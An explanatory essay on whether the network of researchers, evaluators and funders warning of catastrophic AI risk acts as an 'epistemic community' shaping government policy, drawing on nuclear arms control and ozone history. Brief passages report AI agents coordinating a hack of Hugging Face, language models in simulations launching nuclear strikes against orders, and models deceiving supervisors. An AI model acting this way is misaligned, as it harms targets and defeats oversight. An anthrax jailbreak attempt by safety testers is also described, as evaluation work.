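# How expert networks carry catastrophic AI risk concerns into national policymaking

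## What an epistemic community is and who warns governments about AI

Governments often receive technical warnings that their officials cannot check. A minister may hear that a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that future models might act against the wishes of the companies that build them. She probably has no training in biology or machine learning, and the experts she could ask may disagree. She still has to decide whether to believe the warning and what to do about it.

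Political scientists were studying this problem long before governments took up AI. One influential answer is that officials in this position turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) Scholars developed the idea by studying cases such as nuclear arms control and the ozone layer. Over the past decade, researchers, institutes, evaluators, funders and campaign groups have warned governments that AI could cause mass death or comparable harm, up to human extinction. Together they make up the AI risk network. It is an open question whether that network is an epistemic community or something else, such as a lobby or a social movement.

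### Haas's definition

Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", with "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" in that domain. Most later work uses this definition. The members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must have four things in common.

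They share values that give them a reason to act. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* reports that more than 1,000 AI scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It is a judgement about what deserves attention and makes no technical claim beyond assuming that the risk exists.

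They also share causal beliefs, or views about what leads to what. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), who counted those signatures in an article for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, sets out a typical chain of these beliefs. Companies may soon build AI that competes with people at almost all valuable mental work. Such systems could then do AI research themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. Science and industry would advance faster than institutions could adapt. In those conditions people might lose control of AI systems, meaning that the systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Or a small group might use the systems to seize power or make weapons. Anyone who accepts this chain can see where a government might try to break it, for instance by testing models before companies release them, but someone who rejects an early link has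 much less reason to support such a policy.

Haas's third requirement is shared notions of validity, the criteria by which members decide what counts as good evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, proposed one such criterion in July 2026. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute argued that people should always read an estimate of a model's hacking ability alongside the amount of computing power the test allowed, because a test that allows little can miss what the model would do with more.

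Finally, the members have a common policy enterprise, which is a set of practices they direct at a set of problems, presumably because they believe this will make people better off. In AI, the most visible of these practices is the search for dangerous abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at the institute tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, then turned to a custom algorithm when it refused. Independent groups run similar tests.

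The idea is older than Peter Haas's article. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) traces it to Ludwik Fleck, who wrote about "thought collectives" in 1935, and to Thomas Kuhn's 1962 account of scientists who work within a shared paradigm. The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the phrase "epistemic community" in 1968. Ernst Haas brought the concept into international relations, and his student John Ruggie broadened it in 1975 to include a whole way of looking at social reality. Peter Haas, Ernst Haas's son, narrowed it again to a set of people whom a researcher could identify.

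Ernst Haas thought that epistemic communities accept tests of their beliefs that outsiders also accept. His son Peter required only that the members agree on the tests among themselves, and he doubted that outsiders could evaluate those tests. If Peter is right, a minister who hears a warning about AI is judging the experts' training, reputation and agreement with one another, and hardly the evidence itself. Peter Haas also said explicitly that his theory concerns influence and leaves open whether the advice is correct, so a government's acceptance of AI warnings would not by itself show that the warnings are sound.

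### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas called the causal logic of his theory simple. It runs from uncertainty through interpretation to institutionalisation.

Haas had two kinds of uncertainty in mind. A state's success may depend on what other states do, and an action may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. AI involves both. A country that slows its own developers cannot be sure that others will follow, and nobody knows how capable models will be in three years. Drawing on the philosopher Jon Elster, Haas argued that officials in this position can at most list the possible outcomes and cannot assign them probabilities. They often do not notice how little they understand until a crisis makes them seek help. Experts can also cause the crisis, when one of their findings reaches the news and puts pressure on everyone at once.

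At that point, officials need an interpretation that explains how a process works and what a given action would probably bring about. Raw data and guesses about other people's intentions are not enough. When OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, a minister would have learned very little from a log of their actions. Coefficient Giving, which funds the research group Redwood Research, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. Whoever explains such an event influences the choice of remedy, because blaming careless security leads to different rules from blaming the way the agents learned their goals.

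Scholars disagree about how far officials defer to experts at this stage. Haas noted that organisation theorists expect officials to follow whoever offers credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect leaders to take only the advice that serves ends they already had or helps them build a coalition. Haas accepted that both could happen, and added that experts brought in for political reasons sometimes move policy in a direction the government had not planned.

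Expert advice lasts longer once it is institutionalised, meaning that the advisers hold posts and their ideas become part of offices, procedures and law. Haas thought institutionalisation could keep states cooperating even after a shift in the balance of power that first supported their cooperation. Britain is probably the clearest AI case. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning and a signatory of the extinction statement, sits on the institute's advisory board. The Star reports that other countries are beginning to treat the institute as a model.

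The state's own concerns also seem to have had some effect on the work of the experts who joined it. The interim director of the AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In 2025 the institute took on what it calls a more focused remit, and its name changed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

### Communities, lobbies and professions

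Many other groups bring knowledge to governments. Haas distinguished them by whether their members share values and whether they share beliefs about cause and effect. The AI examples in the last column are additions to his scheme.

| Type of group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the researchers and evaluators who warn of catastrophe |
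| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | A campaign to halt AI development |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Machine-learning researchers as a whole |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | A parliamentary committee on technology |

Haas proposed distinguishing an epistemic community from an interest group by how its members would respond if new findings undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. He gave the example of whaling, where the scientists who studied whales behaved differently from both the whaling industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied against whaling. The AI equivalent would be a researcher who stopped calling for tests of bioweapon risk because years of good tests had found nothing to worry about. Such a withdrawal could happen,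 but it is hard to observe while the evidence keeps changing.

Cross distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups by what they rely on to persuade. Advocacy networks rely on ideals, multinational companies on self-interest, and lobbies on a fixed agenda. An epistemic community's goals have to follow from its expert knowledge. If its goals come from some other motive, it loses its authority with officials. The AI risk network is hard to classify this way because it includes people of nearly every sort. For example, a campaigner may have strong ideals but no technical training, while a safety researcher at an AI company has the training but works for an employer with a great deal of money at stake.

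An epistemic community is also different from a profession. In Haas's example, economists are a profession, and the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. AI researchers are also a profession, and they disagree about catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, for example, has called worries about extinction "preposterous", according to 80,000 Hours. The researchers who do fear catastrophe are therefore at most an epistemic community within the profession.

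Claire Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's introduction, and reported that hardly any scholars in this literature check for the four shared features. Most use the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice. The AI risk network qualifies in that sense, but we learn nothing about it by applying the term so loosely.

### When experts persuade

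An epistemic community can meet every part of the definition and still fail to influence a government. Cross condensed an earlier review by the political scientist Anthony Zito and sorted the findings on when such communities succeed into five groups.

| Group of conditions | Experts are more likely to persuade when |
|---|---|
| Scope conditions | the issue is new or complex; the uncertainty continues and the issue is politically prominent; decision-makers are unhappy with past policies and present problems |
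| Access to decision-makers (Cross's "political opportunity structure") | they can reach all the top decision-makers they need; they anticipate what other actors want and will do |
| Phase of the policy process | they try to influence the terms of the first debate rather than the decision itself; they deal with a technical stage of the work rather than with broad political beliefs |
| Coalition building | competing networks are less cohesive or less certain of their aims; they share a high level of professional norms and status |
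| Policy field coherence | respected quantitative data exist; the issue concerns natural systems rather than social ones; their norms and goals fit those of existing institutions |

AI appears to meet some of these conditions. Officials are uncertain about it, and it has become a prominent subject. There are also quantitative data, including those in the AI Security Institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the report as offering "hard numbers" in place of speculation. Those numbers measure what present models can do. They are less directly relevant to loss of control, because the warning there is mainly about systems that do not exist yet.

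The condition about natural systems fits AI badly, because the danger from a model depends partly on how companies train it and who gets to use it, whereas atmospheric chemistry stays the same whatever governments decide. Some of the conditions also conflict. Political prominence makes officials want advice, but experts have the most influence at technical stages, away from the broad political argument. A network that makes its issue prominent may therefore lose some of its influence.

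The conditions in the table are better used as a guide to where to look than as a scorecard. Cross herself complains that most of the research looks at single cases and at scientists, and several of the findings come from studies of European Union policymaking. She adds her own hypothesis that professional norms and personal ties within a community matter even more than expertise, and that a group with strong ties can disagree about substance at first and still persuade outsiders.

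### The AI risk network

The network has no membership list, and estimates of its size depend on who is counted. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that found about 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, meaning extinction or an equally permanent disaster. It thinks this figure is probably too low because the analysis covered only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. Its own estimate is a few thousand. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. Many of the people working on AI risks do technical research and never meet an official, so the number who brief governments is presumably much smaller.

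Researchers supply most of the causal beliefs. Some work in universities, for example at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Others work in nonprofits such as Redwood Research or Resolution, a new organisation that studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Evaluators measure what models can do and how they behave. METR and Apollo Research do this outside government. The AI safety institutes, which include Britain's and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience turn the research into proposals that civil servants can use. Campaign groups, including PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, warn legislators and the public in blunter terms.

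Company staff partly belong to the network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed the extinction statement. People also move between these types of organisation. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British institute, and now leads Resolution. Careers like his build the personal ties that Cross regards as a source of strength, but they also make it harder for an official to know how many independent opinions she is hearing.

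The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The 2025 commitments were about a third of its giving to all causes that year, which its chief executive put at over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

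Little of this money goes to lobbying. The largest grants pay for research and measurement: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But a single donor now supports a good part of the network's scientific work, and its critics have noticed this dependence. Smaller funders include Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

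More money may come from the AI companies' own wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in March 2026 after an earlier commitment of $25 billion, though Fortune (2026) reports that the new funding also covers health research, jobs and children's mental health. The Next Web cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion for the combined philanthropic assets of the foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. If even a small share went to AI safety, much of the money behind the network's warnings would come from wealth created by the companies it warns about. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defends private funding as a way to pay for public goods until regulators are ready, and notes that the British and US government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

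There are three views of what this network is doing. Some say its members are teaching uncertain governments what their own interests are, much as Haas described. Critics say it is a movement, held together by shared convictions and a few donors' money, that presents its agenda as expertise. Others say governments take up expert warnings only when the warnings serve a purpose they already had.

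## The view that experts teach governments where their interests lie

A government facing a new technical problem may not know what it wants. A finance minister usually knows whether she wants a smaller deficit, but an official who has just heard of a hole in the ozone layer has no settled view of which policy would serve her country. Haas built his theory on this uncertainty. He granted that the balance of power and domestic pressure limit what a state can do, but he thought they usually leave it considerable choice, and that what it chooses depends on how its officials understand the problem. In his account, states try to reduce uncertainty as well as to gain wealth and power, so whoever explains a problem can change what a state pursues.

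Experts can teach governments where their interests lie by telling officials directly, or by pointing out which features of the problem matter and letting officials draw the conclusion. Once one government is persuaded, it can press others to follow, so a fairly small group with contacts in one powerful government may change policy in many countries. On this view, the AI risk network teaches officials about new threats to things they already value. A minister who already wants to keep people alive does not need new values to care that a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

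Emanuel Adler, who wrote the arms control study in Haas's special issue, also wrote its conclusion with Haas, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992). They describe a kind of evolution in which experts devise new policies, carry them from country to country, and help along the political process by which governments adopt some and drop others. To find out whether experts had made a difference, contributors to the issue compared officials in the same country at different times, and countries with active experts to countries without them. Haas had already studied pollution control in the Mediterranean. John Ikenberry's chapter on the postwar economic settlement served as a limiting case, in which experts could agree only on matters outside the political fight. The view looks strongest for arms control and ozone.

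### How a theory of deterrence became a treaty

In the 1950s, a loose group of economists, physicists and strategists disagreed with both sides of much of the American argument about nuclear weapons, those who wanted to get rid of them and those who wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Many of the group worked at Harvard, MIT or the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. One of the group's central ideas came from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that two nuclear-armed enemies would both lose from a war that neither wants, so they have something to bargain about even as enemies.

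The reasoning that led from there to a treaty on missile defence went roughly like this. Neither side will attack as long as the other could take the first blow and still hit back. The danger is a crisis in which one side thinks it could strike first and escape the reply. A missile shield can encourage that thought, harmless as it seems, because it would only have to stop the few missiles the enemy had left after the first strike. The enemy would build more missiles to get through the shield, and both countries would spend a great deal of money to be no safer. So they ought to agree to leave most of their cities undefended.

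Few voters or generals would have reached this conclusion by themselves. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, explains why leaders took it seriously. No two countries had fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody could check the theory against experience. Leaders based their expectations on "causal theories and abstract propositions and models", which were influential because they looked scientific and technical.

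The group quickly reached people in office. Its members held a summer study near Boston in 1960 and filled a special issue of the journal *Daedalus* that autumn. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* the next year. John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, made Jerome Wiesner of MIT his science adviser, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, hired analysts from RAND. Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. The ideas now had the backing of officials and an agency, a stage Haas calls institutionalisation.

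A treaty took another decade. McNamara came to believe that a national missile shield would speed up the arms race, and in June 1967 he and President Johnson made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin saw no sense in objecting to weapons that protect people. In a public speech that September, McNamara argued against a large shield but announced a small one, largely because of pressure from Congress and the military. Meanwhile, American scientists kept discussing the theory with Soviet colleagues in smaller private groups and at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear weapons that had begun in 1957. Formal talks opened in November 1969. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each.

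Adler concludes that American experts supplied the theory, that the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union and led to the treaty. The spread to the Soviet Union is the hardest part to establish, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. A national shield would have been very expensive and probably would not have worked, and the Americans might have built a better one. Those motives could have produced a treaty without anyone learning anything. They explain less well why the American government raised the subject first and offered to limit its own defences when it had the richer economy and probably the better technology. On that point, Adler's account seems stronger than rival explanations.

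The experts disagreed among themselves. Adler describes their community as "really an aggregation of several factions" that shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. They were divided even over missile defence. Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND on the vulnerability of American bombers had done much to show why a country must be able to retaliate, defended Nixon's missile shield in 1969, while Wiesner campaigned against it. Donald Brennan, who edited the *Daedalus* papers as a book, also favoured defences, and popularised the acronym MAD for mutual assured destruction because he thought the doctrine was mad. Some leading experts therefore did not want the treaty that is now the leading example of expert success in arms control. An AI risk network whose members disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive could presumably still teach governments something, if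 its factions shared enough common ground against people who see nothing to worry about.

Some people who worry about AI have used Adler's work as a guide. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do good effectively, recommends his article and is also titled *The emergence of cooperation*. The post describes the arms controllers as "in many ways similar to the EA community" and concludes that experts can influence powerful institutions through strategic action. A commenter had already drawn lessons from Adler's work for governing military AI.

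The later history is less encouraging, as the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* follows the network of scientists and strategists into the 1990s, when they supported joint American and Russian programmes on arms control and nonproliferation. Many of those programmes faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. Haas expected institutions to keep states cooperating after the balance of power had shifted, and in this case they did so for a while.

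### Ozone scientists, DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone case allows a better test because the scientists made claims about something instruments could measure. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because these gases were stable and nontoxic. Richard Benedick (2005), who had led the American delegation in the ozone talks, told a Senate committee that CFCs had passed every customary industrial test, and that nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles up. The British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the atmosphere with an instrument he had designed and assumed they were inert. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of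 California, Irvine, explained how CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs drift upwards unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and survives the reaction, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. Lovelock had the data but saw no danger in them, which illustrates Haas's point that officials need an interpretation more than they need measurements.

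The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the European Community adopted weaker limits in 1980. Progress then slowed. The science was hard for outsiders to judge. Haas counted at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 or fewer of these. Forecasts also depended on guesses about future sales. If emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent, the projected harm to public health was 90 per cent higher.

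In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. NASA and other agencies published a three-volume assessment in 1986, and that November the State Department set out its principles for a treaty. American negotiators wanted to limit each country's consumption of CFCs, and they calculated it like this:

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

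This gave governments a quantity they could calculate from factory and customs records. During the talks, scientists met to compare their models' predictions for different cuts. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic losses, governments agreed in Montreal to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. A month later, Michael McElroy, an atmospheric physicist at Harvard, told Congress that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible. In June 1990, 93 countries agreed to ban the chemicals. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Montreal Protocol has ended 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting substances.

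Haas credits the experts with affecting both the timing and the strictness of the rules. They persuaded individual officials and took over some decision-making channels. Most important, in his view, they influenced the United States government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the circumstances in which every other government and company had to decide.

One difficulty with this claim is deciding who counts as an expert. A chart of Haas's community, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland, McElroy and several NASA scientists. It also includes Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If Benedick belongs to the community, then it is partly true by definition that the community influenced American policy. Haas could reply that Benedick joined by accepting the scientists'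 causal beliefs, and that this is what successful teaching looks like. That is a reasonable reply, but we would then need to know what changed Benedick's mind.

Other scholars think money mattered most. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont pursued its economic interests, since CFCs were becoming less profitable and international rules offered it and a few other producers the chance of more lucrative new markets in substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) adds that the ozone problem lent itself to a technical solution, which gave a central role to the companies that controlled the technology. Falkner objects to the usual picture of states setting standards and companies adapting to them. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, identified the leading substitute in 1976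 and patented a process for making it in 1980. As substitutes appeared, the case for action came to depend less on scientific certainty and more on economic benefit.

The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the dates. If having a substitute had been enough to bring agreement, agreement should have come soon after 1980, but it came in 1987. The substitutes cost more to make than CFCs, so they had little market until the law restricted CFCs. DuPont's interest in selling them therefore depended on the prospect of regulation, which depended on the science. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves include the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation among the causes. Someone has to convince a company that rules are coming at home before it has this reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors.

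The producers' interests explain much of what came afterwards. Britain, home to the large CFC producer ICI, resisted strict controls inside the European Community until 1988. Margaret Thatcher changed course that autumn, after a panel of British scientists had published two reports on ozone, which fits Haas's view, but also several months after DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs, which fits his critics'. Probably the scientists made regulation likely and the substitutes made it cheap enough to spread, though Benedick thought the outcome was "a near thing" even with the substitutes. Nobody can know what would have happened without them, but climate scientists have had decades of evidence and far less success against fossil fuels, which are much harder to replace.

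Advanced AI does not yet have a substitute like the new refrigerants that replaced CFCs. The nearest equivalent would be a safer but more expensive kind of model, whose developer would gain if a law banned the cheaper kind.

### Belfield's assessment of AI researchers in 2020

Haydn Belfield (2020), a member of the AI risk network, asked in *Activism by the AI Community* whether AI researchers could expect the same kind of influence. He applied the conditions that Cross had collected one by one. He worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was partly assessing his own colleagues. His "AI community" was broader than the AI risk network and included engineers, students and campaigners who had organised against autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and military contracts.

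This community had achieved some results over the previous six years. In 2015 it produced an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed, and another on autonomous weapons, which 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time Belfield wrote. Its members had helped get autonomous weapons onto the agenda of a United Nations arms control forum. They had contributed to over 30 national and international AI strategies, and the European Commission had taken advice from a group of 52 experts.

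| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | What he expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Scope conditions | Favourable: AI was new, complex and politically prominent | The uncertainty would last, though any sense of crisis might fade |
| Access to decision-makers | Good: researchers reached top people in governments and companies, and had anticipated what national delegations would want in the weapons talks | Access would continue; they might or might not go on anticipating others so well |
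| Policy field coherence | Favourable: there were respected data on bias and on how often systems made mistakes | Data would improve, except on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons that nobody had yet deployed |
| Phase of the policy process | Favourable: activism in 2015 had shaped the first terms of debate and then national principles | The terms would harden and become entangled with broader political beliefs, though new capabilities would keep raising new problems |
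| Coalition building | Fairly good: researchers were more cohesive than people who played the problems down, and had high professional status | Unclear, above all on military AI, where those who favoured working with armed forces might prove more united |

Belfield thought that "the window of influence may be shrinking" but would probably not close, because the subject would stay uncertain and complex. Haas's theory suggests that politics would narrow the window because experts can teach officials where their interests lie only while the officials are unsure. Once a party or ministry has taken a position, it will look for experts who agree.

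Belfield was generous in judging policy field coherence. Cross's test was whether an issue concerns natural systems, which AI fits badly. Belfield replaced it with an easier test, whether the issue concerns technical systems, and counted AI as a favourable case because it involves machines as well as people. The data he mentioned, on bias and error rates, also had little bearing on human extinction.

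Some of the successes Belfield described came from bargaining power, which he analysed separately from persuasion. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees were hard to replace, and Google gave way without anyone persuading the Pentagon that its interests lay elsewhere. At the time, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. This kind of influence depends on a shortage of researchers and would exist whether or not they were right. It also works much more directly on companies than on legislatures.

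### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

People who warn about AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale.

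The most useful resemblance between the arms controllers in Adler's case and people who warn about loss of control of AI is in the kind of evidence they have. Ozone scientists could eventually point to a hole in the ozone layer, but the arms controllers had only a theory, and deterrence is hard to test because it succeeds when nothing happens. Those who warn about AI are in a similar position because they are describing systems more capable than any that exist. Adler's case shows that governments will sometimes act on that sort of argument, but it cannot show that the argument was right, since the absence of a nuclear war has several possible explanations, including luck.

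Earlier nuclear history is less encouraging. After the discovery of fission in 1938, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research secret and to alert officials to the danger. Hatz reports Katja Grace's finding that his success was at best limited or ambiguous. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe write that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive, including the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan failed, and Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. They also conclude that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from limits.

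This comparison is a problem for the strong version of the teaching view. In 1946 the experts had excellent access to government. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind the report that the Baruch Plan drew on, and the war had given physicists enormous prestige, but they still could not get an agreement. A different group of experts succeeded in 1972, when the main change was that both countries were now vulnerable. Experts seem able to show governments interests they have overlooked, but they have much more trouble when rivals' interests really do conflict. If the United States and China each believe they can win a race to advanced AI and keep the advantage, their position is closer to that of 1946.

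Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons make the experts' task harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, lists three, taken from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital and advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters. And AI changes so fast that the technology may have moved on before negotiators finish. The arms controllers of the 1960s had to convince a fairly small number of people in the two governments that owned the weapons, while today's experts have to convince governments that must then impose controls on companies.

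The greatest practical difficulty is verification. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describe how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off, and any trained inspector could check the reading. Nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI model, and attempts to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Two countries could sign an agreement and then rely on models whose behaviour in a crisis neither could guarantee. In one simulation study, five language models from 2023 playing national leaders all tended to escalate, and a 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including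 nuclear strikes against orders.

Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by counting chips. A country needs large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models, much as it needs enriched uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, and only a few companies can make these chips. Hatz notes that chips are easier to hide than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, and that anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it, which isn't true of a bomb. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that governments develop the methods in advance. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that limits on computing power would be easier to defend if they applied only to military systems.

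Fujimoto and Benz also consider the Biological Weapons Convention, a closer but less encouraging precedent than nuclear arms control. It covers a field with many private actors, widely available skills and research that serves both peaceful and military ends. Decades of negotiation have not given it a formal verification system, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder.

Hatz replies to sceptics that a historical comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes, or get people to take an ambitious proposal seriously. Warnings seem the most dependable of these uses, since a difference between the two technologies is often what makes the warning informative. Borrowing concepts is riskier. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold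 back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. This works only if rivals can tell that such a bid is under way, and the purpose of a data centre is much harder to recognise than that of a missile silo.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research, and they cite Haas, Adler and Cross on how expert networks help adversaries cooperate. They would include diplomats, military strategists, civilian leaders and eventually AI models in these networks. The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own account of models that deceive their supervisors. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and they concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come. For now they recommend confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their activities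 without agreeing to limits. They also say that researchers have not yet fully understood or formally defined the problems an AI treaty would have to solve. The arms controllers had largely done that work by 1961, but a treaty took another eleven years.

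## The view that AI risk warnings come from a funded movement

Critics of the AI risk network think events ran in a different order from the teaching view, in which experts learn something about the world and then tell governments. In their account, a group of people first became convinced, largely by philosophical argument, that AI might end humanity. Rich donors who shared this conviction then paid to recruit and train more people, set up institutes to study the danger, and place staff in government policymaking offices. When officials later wanted expert advice, much of what they could get came from people this movement had trained or paid.

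This can be a problem even if nobody is lying. Suppose a senator in 2023 hears about extinction from a fellow in her own office, then from a think tank witness at a hearing, then from a university researcher. If one foundation helped to pay all three and they all read the same web forums, she has something closer to one independent opinion, though she may well believe she has three. The critics also think the network's goals came before its expertise, which on Cross's account would make it lose its authority with officials.

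### How the community recruits and decides what it knows

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful version of this view. The five researchers worked together at Princeton and began in 2022 by studying the grants of the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund dissolved after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Shazeda Ahmed wanted to know how money drew in people from outside the AI safety community. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some recipients were computer science professors who used a grant to get out of teaching for a term and never looked into the donor's aims.

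The study treats AI safety as an "epistemic culture", a term from the sociology of science for the habits and institutions through which a group comes to accept something as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, and the study draws on the community's online activity and research programmes.

Ahmed and her colleagues trace the origins of three ideas. The first is effective altruism, a movement that grew up around Oxford philosophers who wanted to find out which charitable donations did the most good. Early favourites were malaria nets and deworming pills. The second is existential risk, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise. If the future could hold trillions of people, even slightly reducing the chance of extinction might outweigh a great deal of good done today. The third, AI safety, applied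 this concern to machines. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern work on alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and whose writings drew many of today's researchers into the field.

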